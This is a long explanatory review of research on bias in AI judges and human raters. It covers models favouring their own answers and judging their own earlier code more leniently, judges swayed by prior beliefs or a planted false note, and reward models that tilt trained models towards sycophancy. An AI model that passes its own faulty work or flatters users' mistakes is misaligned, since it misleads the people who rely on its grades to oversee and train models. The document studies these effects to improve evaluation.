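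Even this check can't distinguish favouritism from a repeated misunderstanding. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when it writes a program, it may misinterpret it the same way when it marks the program. It would then accept its own bug but still catch a different bug in another model's work, even without preferring its own work. Either way, GPT-5 would receive credit for programs that don't work, so the effect on a ranking is the same.

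Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to how well a judge recognised its own answers than to perplexity. This supports recognition more than Wataoka and colleagues' familiarity explanation, although a judge might recognise its own answers by the same mistakes that lead it to accept them. With the simple instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they marked each one separately.

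The researchers repeated the experiment with medical conversations from HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion. They compared each judge's ratings with the majority verdict of five AI judges and adjusted for the judge's general leniency. By this measure, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model by almost 11. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of other models, so the bias isn't universal even on subjective criteria.

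### Newer models on doctors' questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight unlabelled answers from best to worst. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

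On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed some self-preference. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Self-preference in this test didn't depend on seeing the models' names. When the researchers revealed which model wrote each answer for 200 of the questions, the average gap barely changed, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

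A smaller gap doesn't always mean a fairer judge. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but the gap could hardly have been larger, because the others already ranked those answers second on average and Claude Opus 5 ranked them first almost every time.

The results also differed between scores and ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5. It may give low scores to all answers, but slightly higher ones to its own. A developer who looked only at the scores it gave its own answers would have concluded that it was biased against them.

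These rankings don't show which judge was right, because the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete. They also combine accuracy with usefulness, completeness and the quality of the sources. The judges generally ranked longer answers higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length. A model trained to value thoroughness might write thorough answers and rank all thorough answers highly, including its own. That could produce much of the gap even if the model made no errors about medical facts and didn't recognise its own answers.

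## Does a model mark its own earlier answer more leniently?

AI judges often give work a better mark when the conversation presents it as their own earlier output than when the same work appears in a user's message. In the most informative experiment, which used computer code, the extra leniency went mainly to code that didn't work. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper describes its main comparison in two different ways.

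Khullar and colleagues call this *self-attribution bias*. The same judge rates the same answer, and only the answer's place in the conversation changes. So the bias, unlike self-preference, can't come from better writing or from a false belief held by the judge.

### The same code in three places

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. Khullar and colleagues compared three arrangements:

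- *Same turn:* the user asks for an answer and a rating of it, and the model gives both in one reply.
- *Next turn:* the answer appears as the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- *Fresh conversation:* the user pastes the answer into a new conversation as a proposed solution and asks for a rating. This is the baseline.

In the test with the clearest ground truth, the models wrote patches, which are proposed changes to a program, for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software projects. They rated how correct the patches were on a scale up to 10. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common, and ran each problem's test suite to see which patches worked.

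The AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the next turn. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the judge ranked about 1 pair wrongly at baseline, 11 in the same turn and 8 in the next turn, counting each tie as half an error.

However, it isn't clear what the 0.99 refers to. One passage of the paper gives it as the baseline for a model's own patches. Another passage, and Khullar and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong, give it as the result for patches by a different model. According to the graph's caption, GPT-5 wrote all the patches, and the comparison is between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges.

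If 0.99 is the baseline for the model's own patches, moving those patches within the conversation caused the whole drop. If 0.99 is Claude's result and 0.89 is GPT-5's, Claude may be the better judge of this code. Both could be true, since more than one condition may have reached 0.99. The caption supports the first reading, because it reports that baseline ratings barely differed between the two conditions and that GPT-5's ratings rose when the patches appeared as its own.

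An AUROC of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a judge that reads code without running it. One LessWrong reader noticed that most judges rated GPT-5's patches no higher than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and asked whether the ratings were very informative. If the ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, GPT-5's patches should have scored higher, unless both models solved a similar share of the problems.

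### Why leniency towards wrong answers matters more

Suppose a judge rates two working patches 7 and 9 and two failing patches 3 and 5, and a developer accepts anything rated 6 or higher. If every rating rises by one point, the developer can raise the threshold to 7 and make the same decisions. But if only the failing patches' ratings rise, to 6 and 8, any threshold that accepts the working patch rated 7 also accepts the failing patch rated 8.

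GPT-5's ratings changed in roughly this way, rising more for failing patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch, than for working ones. Ratings of working patches may have risen less because they were already near the top of the scale.

The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had actually written the patch in the judge's earlier turn. This rules out a follow-up question making judges more generous in general, because that would have raised the ratings of other models' patches too. It also means that testing a judge on a fixed set of other models' answers, which is common, can miss the bias. A developer might measure an AUROC of 0.99 on such a test and choose a threshold based on it, but in use the judge would be marking its own answers, with an AUROC nearer 0.9.

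In the fresh conversation, by contrast, judges rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches. This seems to conflict with Pombal and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 accepted its own failing programs far more often than other models', even though nothing named the author. But the two experiments measured different things, and an average rating can hide a difference that affects only a few failing programs.

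Khullar and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions, including 1,000 with no right answer. The models rated every option, picked one and then rated the options again. They tended to raise their rating of the option they had picked. With open questions, the bias was modest and inconsistent. A model that has just worked through an answerable question may have good reason to be more confident in its choice, so these results are weaker evidence of bias than the code ratings.

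Khullar and colleagues and *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* also both found that models tended to rate risky actions as less risky when the actions seemed to be their own. The newest models Khullar and colleagues tested date from August 2025, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Correcting an error in someone else's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured whether models correct a mistake, rather than how they grade it. It put the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model wrote a new reply. The simplest errors were answers such as "3" to 1 + 1.

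The 14 main models were not reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The table shows their average accuracy. The last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Task | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
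| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui calls the drop from the first column to the second the "self-correction blind spot" and measures it as a share of the first column. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, correctly answered 97% of school mathematics problems when the error was the user's and 66% when the error was its own, a blind spot of about 33%. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%.

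This doesn't mean that models judge 64.5% of their own errors to be correct. Nobody had asked the model to check its reply for errors, and it could stop writing without mentioning one, whereas it had to respond when the error was in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who seems to be speaking from the effect of where the error falls in the conversation, and so makes no claim about authorship.

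The errors in the table were also planted. Tsui separately collected mistakes that three small models had made in mathematics and factual answers and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could therefore catch some of their own mistakes, though some of these corrections might have happened on any second attempt, wherever the mistake appeared.

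### Keeping or dropping a first answer

Models can be stubborn about their earlier answers and still defer too much to criticism. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on the latitudes of cities, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer less often, on average, when it could see its first choice. When a second model gave no advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. When the second model disagreed, Gemma changed 39% of the answers it could see and 85% of those it couldn't.

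Some of this deference was reasonable, because the prompt told Gemma how accurate the other model was. Suppose Gemma is 75% sure of its answer, and a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds in favour of Gemma's answer fall from 3:1 to about 1.3:1, which is a 56% chance of being right, so Gemma should keep it. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement changed its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as this kind of calculation justifies. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 27%, and it would switch answers. When the advice agreed with its answer, Gemma gave it only about 1.1 times its proper weight.

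The two errors can partly cancel each other out. Gemma was about 21 percentage points too confident when it saw its own answer and received no advice, but only about 9 points too confident when it saw its answer and the other model disagreed. GPT-4o deferred more than Gemma. When the other model disagreed, GPT-4o changed 84% of the answers it could see and 88% of those it couldn't.

Kumaran and colleagues studied answers rather than grades, but if a judge behaved the same way, rechecking would be unreliable. The judge would tend to repeat its earlier verdict when it can see it and abandon it when it is told of a disagreement, so neither response would be strong evidence about whether the original verdict was right.

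In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its real answer, so its tendency to keep a visible answer wasn't simple copying. When the user asked for a final answer, the model could reject an obvious error that seemed to be its own, which supports the suspicion that Tsui's models left some errors alone because nobody had asked them to check.

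### How far the comparison with people goes

People also tend to favour an option because they chose it. Kumaran and colleagues point out that in people, as in Gemma, the effect depends on believing that they made the choice themselves. They argue that both people and models have a drive for self-consistency. People and models do behave similarly here, but there is only weak evidence that they do so for the same reason.

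Festinger's theory of dissonance suggests that someone committed to an answer will look for faults in the evidence against it, but the models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment gave opposing advice too much weight. Faulty memory could explain why Mather and colleagues' students credited their chosen candidate with too many good features. It doesn't fit a model marking its earlier answer either, because the full text is in its context.

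Tsui proposes that the blind spot comes from training. Models that have rarely seen a writer stop and correct a mistake may not have learned to do it. In five common collections of training examples, the median example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Further training on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models removed 76% of the blind spot in one small Llama model, and adding "Wait" removed 89% of it on average across the 14 models.

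The apparent speaker still had some influence. Tsui found a pattern in the internal activity of two small models that distinguished errors in the model's own reply from errors in the user's message. Shifting the Llama model's activity towards the "user" side of this pattern raised its success on school mathematics from 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size left it at 2%. Moving the error itself into the user's message raised success to 65%. The word "Wait" also led to corrections but barely affected this pattern, so there seem to be at least two ways to make a model correct itself.

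Training on corrections may not explain Khullar and colleagues' results, because their judges were explicitly told to rate the work. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce its bias in a test of security ratings. A model can find an error in a sum by rechecking it, but a security rating may not offer such a clear check. The two effects may therefore have different causes, even though in both a model judges its own text leniently.

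LessWrong readers suggested two other causes of self-attribution bias. Models may have learned it from human writing, or the work leading up to an answer may influence the rating. In the same-turn arrangement, for example, a model's misreading of the problem could carry over from the patch to the rating.

### Why "you wrote this" had little effect

Khullar and colleagues also had judges rate unsafe patches in a fresh conversation, telling them that they had written the patch themselves, that another model had written it, or nothing about the author. The judges rated security, not correctness, on a scale of 0 to 10. A given judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points across the three conditions. The ratings changed much more when the same patches appeared as the judge's own earlier output.

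This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding that judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. But for research proposals, overall scores differed by only 0.20 points out of 10, and an effect that small could easily be present in Khullar and colleagues' data. Judges also have something more definite to look for when they assess security than when they assess originality.

*An Idea on How LLMs Can Show Self-Serving Bias* describes a pilot study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed to prefer whichever of two responses was labelled as their own. This may be because even a small label effect can decide a pairwise comparison.

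Kumaran and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile because telling Gemma who had given an answer had a large effect. Gemma no longer favoured the visible answer when the prompt attributed it to another model. That attribution contradicted what the conversation implied, whereas Khullar and colleagues told judges that they had written something with no earlier reply to support the claim. Telling a model that an answer isn't its own may have more effect than telling it that the answer is. But the prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could have reduced Gemma's reliance on the answer.

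Removing words such as "your patch" from a prompt is unlikely to remove self-attribution bias. In the code experiment, the next-turn prompt for a rating used "the above patch" instead, and the AUROC was still 0.92.

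## Do graders mark a claim by what they already believe?

Both people and AI judges mark claims by what they already believe. This is partly legitimate when they are judging truth, because a grader needs knowledge to recognise a false answer. The clearest evidence of bias comes from AI judges that had to grade something other than truth, such as how persuasive an argument was, and still gave higher marks to claims they agreed with. People who couldn't judge an answer themselves relied mostly on their belief that the model is usually right.

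### Trusting a model that is usually right

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, check the work of models that know more than they do. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation. Participants may have answered for themselves when they thought they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. They base this on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, where participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none.

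A person who answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking the model's work. Suppose she knows 30 answers out of 100, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Together they get 82.5 right on average, 7.5 more than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, they get 96.5, and her contribution shrinks to 1.5.

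The transcripts can't prove that participants did this. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, which would link long conversations to wrong answers even if the conversations helped. The pattern did not appear in a second task, where participants answered questions about long stories they didn't have time to read in full. Recchia and colleagues point out that few people could have known those answers themselves.

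A follow-up experiment used questions that most participants couldn't answer, on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. Its answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

According to the extended version of the paper, the average probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% after the conversations. Participants were somewhat selective: the odds they gave the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. But they overturned only 72 of its 192 wrong answers, and in 20 of those cases the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they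 would have scored by copying the model every time.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half did, and were right more often when the model was wrong. But Recchia and colleagues had not planned the second comparison, and the arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

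In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but the participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

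The group without the list was right 74% of the time and the group with it 73%, which is not a reliable difference. Neither group did better than someone would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. The list may have failed because it was mediocre. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research would help a layperson find the right answer.

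In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when participants read it and rose again after they did their own research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Many participants said they had become more confident because they had found nothing to contradict the model.

Becoming more confident for this reason isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and someone researching it finds no evidence against it 90% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, she should raise her confidence from 75% to about 82% if she finds no such evidence, and lower it to about 43% if she finds some. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%.

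Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in the wrong answers on average, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing or explained away what they found. They may also have searched mainly for support, which would fit Nickerson's account of confirmation bias. But some may have trusted the model too little at first and corrected this later, and the 12 wrong answers may have been on topics where websites are misleading. A large group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer would help to separate these causes, but only ten people did this.

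The participants also lacked expertise. Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias may be weaker among experts, or when answers are easier to check.

### Attitudes to AI and missed errors

A grader can have a general opinion of AI before she sees any particular model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured such opinions and then tested people on a task with definite answers. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures by hand and knew the right answers from earlier expert work.

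Of the 2,784 people who completed the task, 1,230 had answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and automation in an earlier survey. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct ones. The link between favourable attitudes and lower accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

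This pattern may mean only that sceptics say "incorrect" more readily, without being better at telling right figures from wrong ones. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which favours people who reject many suggestions. If the AI were usually right, the same habit would make sceptics less accurate.

Beck and colleagues did not assign attitudes towards AI at random, so people who dislike AI may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables. They did randomly vary whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, but this made no detectable difference to how people judged the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change someone's existing opinion, or people may have judged each figure afresh, with little regard for how reliable they thought this AI was.

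The kind of error mattered much more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented values, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions to spot. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help people find errors they don't understand.

### Confident wording

Graders also form beliefs while reading. In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers checked model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for particular kinds of error, including factual ones. Some of the models had been given hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, and others to sound cautious and uncertain.

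Changing the tone can also change how many errors an answer contains, so the researchers marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with a normal tone, while the researchers marked fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

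The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are an imperfect standard, and they knew what they were testing. Still, the opposite movements are hard to explain if the crowdworkers were judging only the facts.

Another test in the same paper comes closer to showing how an earlier verdict affects marking. The researchers sometimes showed an answer under the wrong question, as if a sound bread recipe had appeared under a question about bicycle repair. Although told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the question, crowdworkers marked these answers as containing more factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it. If so, a bad first impression can lower an answer's marks for accuracy even when its flaw isn't factual. Developers who train models on such marks may also teach them to sound more certain.

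*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) later found a related effect in AI judges that assess answers about images. The experiment kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation accompanying the answer. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as explanations written to persuade. This design is stricter than rewriting the whole answer, but it doesn't show whether people would respond the same way.

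### AI judges and claims they agree with

An AI judge learns a great deal about the world in training, so it often has a view on a claim before grading it. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such views affect judgements that shouldn't depend on them. They asked 15 models to rate how persuasive short arguments were on a scale of 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were single-sentence assertions with no reasons or evidence.

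In one example, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1. It gave the version with "cannot" a 6 and praised its reliance on evidence, although the sentence contained none. Human raters gave both versions a 1. All 15 models rated the negations of false or harmful claims higher on average than the claims themselves, by up to 3.4 points.

Zahraei and colleagues examined the models' explanations for bare assertions that had scored 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the model said that the argument was unsupported but still scored it highly, often because the claim was true. None of the four prompts the researchers tried removed the gap, including one that told the models to judge rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed.

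Some of the gap may come from caution rather than belief. The model that gave the bleach claim a 1 described it as dangerous as well as unfounded, and developers train models not to endorse dangerous advice. A model might therefore not rate such a claim as persuasive even if it understood the question. Belief and caution are hard to separate here because most of the harmful claims a model has learned to avoid are ones it has also learned are false.

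Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test with other kinds of grading. In one task, seven models checked claims against a supplied document that supported those claims. In another, the models rated the quality of well-written essays that differed only in their conclusions. In a third, they scored two debaters who gave speeches with the same structure on opposite sides. The table shows results for the four models that appear in every set of published examples.

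| Judge | Extra points for the negation of a harmful claim | Rate of overriding a document that supported misinformation | Change in an essay's score for a harmful conclusion | Extra points for the debater on the true side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 90% | −3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 39% | −2.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 89% | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 19% | −0.76 | 0.36 |

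The four models had similar gaps on bare assertions but very different results on the other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B overrode almost nine in ten documents, yet barely marked essays down for their conclusions. Testing a judge on one kind of grading is therefore a poor way to predict how strongly its beliefs will affect another. The models in the table are also small or old, and better ones may behave differently.

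### When a judge should use what it knows

Not all of these results are failures. Suppose a judge is 99.9% sure that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, and it reads a document claiming that it does. If such a document is 19 times as likely to make this claim when it is true as when it is false, the probability that bleach works rises from 0.1% to only about 2%. A judge asked whether the claim is true should still reject it. A judge that accepted every document would be easy to fool, so a developer would be right to prefer one that rejects false claims even when a document supports them.

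The same verdict is a mistake if the task was to say whether the document supports the claim. A teacher marking summaries of a medieval text on medicine should give full marks to a pupil who accurately reports its remedies, even though they don't work. When the models rated persuasiveness, essays and debates, they were told to grade something other than truth, so using their beliefs about the claim was a bias. The document task is harder to interpret because "fact-checking" could mean checking whether the claim is true or whether the document supports it.

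In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judges a clearer instruction, which was to mark an answer correct if it agreed with a supplied reference answer and incorrect otherwise. The researchers then replaced the references with false ones and wrote answers to match. On science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same general type, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the false reference.

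The judges could follow the instructions when they had no strong opposing view. The gap almost vanished when Lee and colleagues took questions the judge had answered wrongly and used its own answer as the replacement. Gaps were also small for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to know well, and larger when the replacement was a famous person. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points.

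Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges relied too heavily on what they had learned in training. But in the test with the judge's own answers, the original reference contradicted the judge's belief, and the judge still followed it about as reliably as it followed its own answer. Disagreement alone therefore wasn't enough to make judges ignore a reference. They seem to have ignored references mainly when they were confident, and on the science questions the confident belief was usually right and the reference absurd. In ordinary grading, ignoring the reference would sometimes keep a model from losing marks because of a mistake in the answer key.

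The danger is greatest when a judge is confident and out of date. If a country replaces its president after a judge's training ends, the judge may mark the new president's name wrong even though the reference gives it. This may happen less often than the science results imply, because judges were more willing to defer to the reference on questions about fast-changing facts.

Some models can follow the reference. GPT-5's accuracy on the same science test fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the version that doesn't. The problem may therefore be much smaller for stronger judges than the averages suggest, at least when the reference is explicit.

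### Failing to weigh contrary evidence

Even a true belief can lead to bias if the grader ignores evidence against it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. Some of the claims had conflicting evidence, and the judges were free to say so. On those claims, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts.

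These verdicts may not come from prior beliefs. A judge may prefer definite verdicts to "conflicting", or may think the evidence on one side is weak. To show that prior belief was responsible, researchers would have to find that each judge's verdicts leaned towards what it believed before seeing any evidence.

A belief supplied just before grading can have a similar effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database after an AI had moved it to a new system. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, which was the evidence it needed. But a false note, supposedly from an expert who had screened the work, led it to fail the run with a score of 0.70. Without the note, the score was 0.99. A single example can't show how common this is.

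Some judges have the opposite weakness and give up their own reading of the evidence too easily. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The judges also received a record of replacements, which could be incomplete, and they deferred to it when it disagreed with the documents. The researchers don't claim that this is true of AI judges in general and can't say why it happened. A judge may have firm views on basic science but none on which of two regulations is in force. If so, confidence in a belief could explain both results, rather than a general tendency to trust or distrust documents.

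### Teaching a model to admire someone who doesn't exist

In most of these experiments, the judge's belief was probably also true, which makes it hard to separate the effect of believing a claim from the effect of its truth. Zahraei and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, so that no fact about him could make one judge's ratings more accurate than another's. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him, then asked both to rate how persuasive statements about him were.

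After the praise, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are extreme examples, but the average changes were between about 1 and 1.7 points. Individual scores were also erratic. In the published examples, "Soriel Anvik is smart" scored 1 before training, while the equally unsupported "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" scored 7. The averages are therefore better evidence than any single score, and they moved in opposite directions after praise and criticism.

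The experiment shows that training a model on favourable or unfavourable documents can change its later grades. The model may have been reasonable to believe the documents, since it had no other information about Anvik. But it was biased to let that belief affect its ratings of persuasiveness, because a bare assertion is equally unsupported whether or not it is flattering.

Zahraei and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents praising a company would rate arguments in the company's favour as more persuasive. This is plausible, and it would mean that an AI judge could favour a company much as an employee might, even with no financial stake in it. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a particular model, it favoured the company behind that model. Training on favourable documents could help to explain this result, although a single sentence in the prompt was enough to change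 which company GPT-4o preferred.

But Zahraei and colleagues did not test a company. Their training was also unusually intense. Each copy of the model was trained on only one side, with either 40 passes through the favourable documents or 500 through the critical ones. A model that learns about its developer from the internet will be trained on praise and criticism together, among vast amounts of unrelated text. The ratings also measured how persuasive claims about Anvik were, and a judge could find praise of its developer more persuasive but still mark a wrong answer from the developer's model as wrong.

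## What happens when biased grades train or rank models?

A bias that many graders share can pass into a model trained on their grades, and collecting more grades doesn't remove it. Researchers have shown parts of this process, mainly for reward models that favour agreement with users' mistakes and for AI judges that favour models trained on the judges' own answers. There appears to be no published study of whether human raters' loyalty to a developer affects a model trained on their grades.

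### From a grade to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model built from raters' choices between pairs of answers. The standard method for building the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first answer. If they prefer it 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is 0.85. If they choose each answer equally often, the gap is zero.

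Suppose raters would choose the better answer 70% of the time, but they make a fifth of their choices at random. They then choose it 66% of the time, and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. Random errors weaken the reward model's preference but don't reverse it. They create only chance differences between equally good answers, and these differences shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

Collecting more comparisons does not reduce a bias that pushes raters' choices in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which a fifth of the choices come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to pick one kind of answer. When two answers are equally good, that kind wins 53% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.12 higher. Their paper is about raters under stress, and they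 have not measured such a shift in real raters, but the arithmetic is the same for any commitment that pushes choices in one direction.

Training can then amplify this bias. The developer trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, this training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by *e*^(gap/penalty), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and the penalty is its strength. With a gap of 0.12 and a penalty of 0.1, the odds rise 3.3-fold. A model that originally gave both kinds of answer equally often would then give the favoured kind 77% of the time, although raters chose it only 53% of the time. Real training only approximates this, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

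### A false lead in a ranking

Many rankings of models use an Elo-type scale, like the one used for chess players. If a model wins a share *p* of its comparisons with another, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but graders choose A in 55% of comparisons, as would happen if one grader in ten always chose A and the rest split evenly. The scale then puts A about 35 points ahead.

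With 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead would run from about −33 to 106 points, so nobody could say which model was ahead. With 10,000 votes, it would run from 28 to 42, which excludes the true difference of zero. This happens because the interval accounts for chance but not for a bias that voters share.

Careless votes do less damage than biased ones. If B were truly 100 points better and a fifth of the votes were random, its measured lead would shrink to about 79 points, but it would still rank first. A 35-point bias towards A would put A first whenever B's true lead was smaller than 35 points.

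Even the interval itself can be too narrow if raters influence one another or work under the same conditions. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Their votes are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters.

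### Agreement and confident wording

The most complete evidence on trained models concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) added a wrong suggestion or an objection from the user to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

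The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to endorse the mistake when the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely when it favoured correction. A reward model's bias can therefore change which answers users receive, although this experiment only selected answers and did not retrain the model. A version trained with RLHF also endorsed mistakes more often than the version before RLHF, but other parts of the training could have contributed.

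A model also drifts less when its answers are already consistent. Under light training, the drift is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model endorsed the mistake before training. For the same reward gap, a model that endorsed the mistake half the time would therefore drift about 25 times as far as one that endorsed it 1% of the time.

The evidence linking this tilt to the raters is less direct. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the reward model develops the same tilt if raters have a suitable average preference for answers that agree with the user. They also cite earlier work in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. They suspect that the tilt is strongest when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, because that person may believe the misconception in the question. If so, a rater's belief about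 a claim could influence a trained model, but they did not test this or measure the beliefs of the people whose choices trained these reward models.

Confident wording may spread in a similar way. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors in assertive answers and also rated such answers higher for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). Factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same rated quality. The two models also differed in size, developer and training data, so Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

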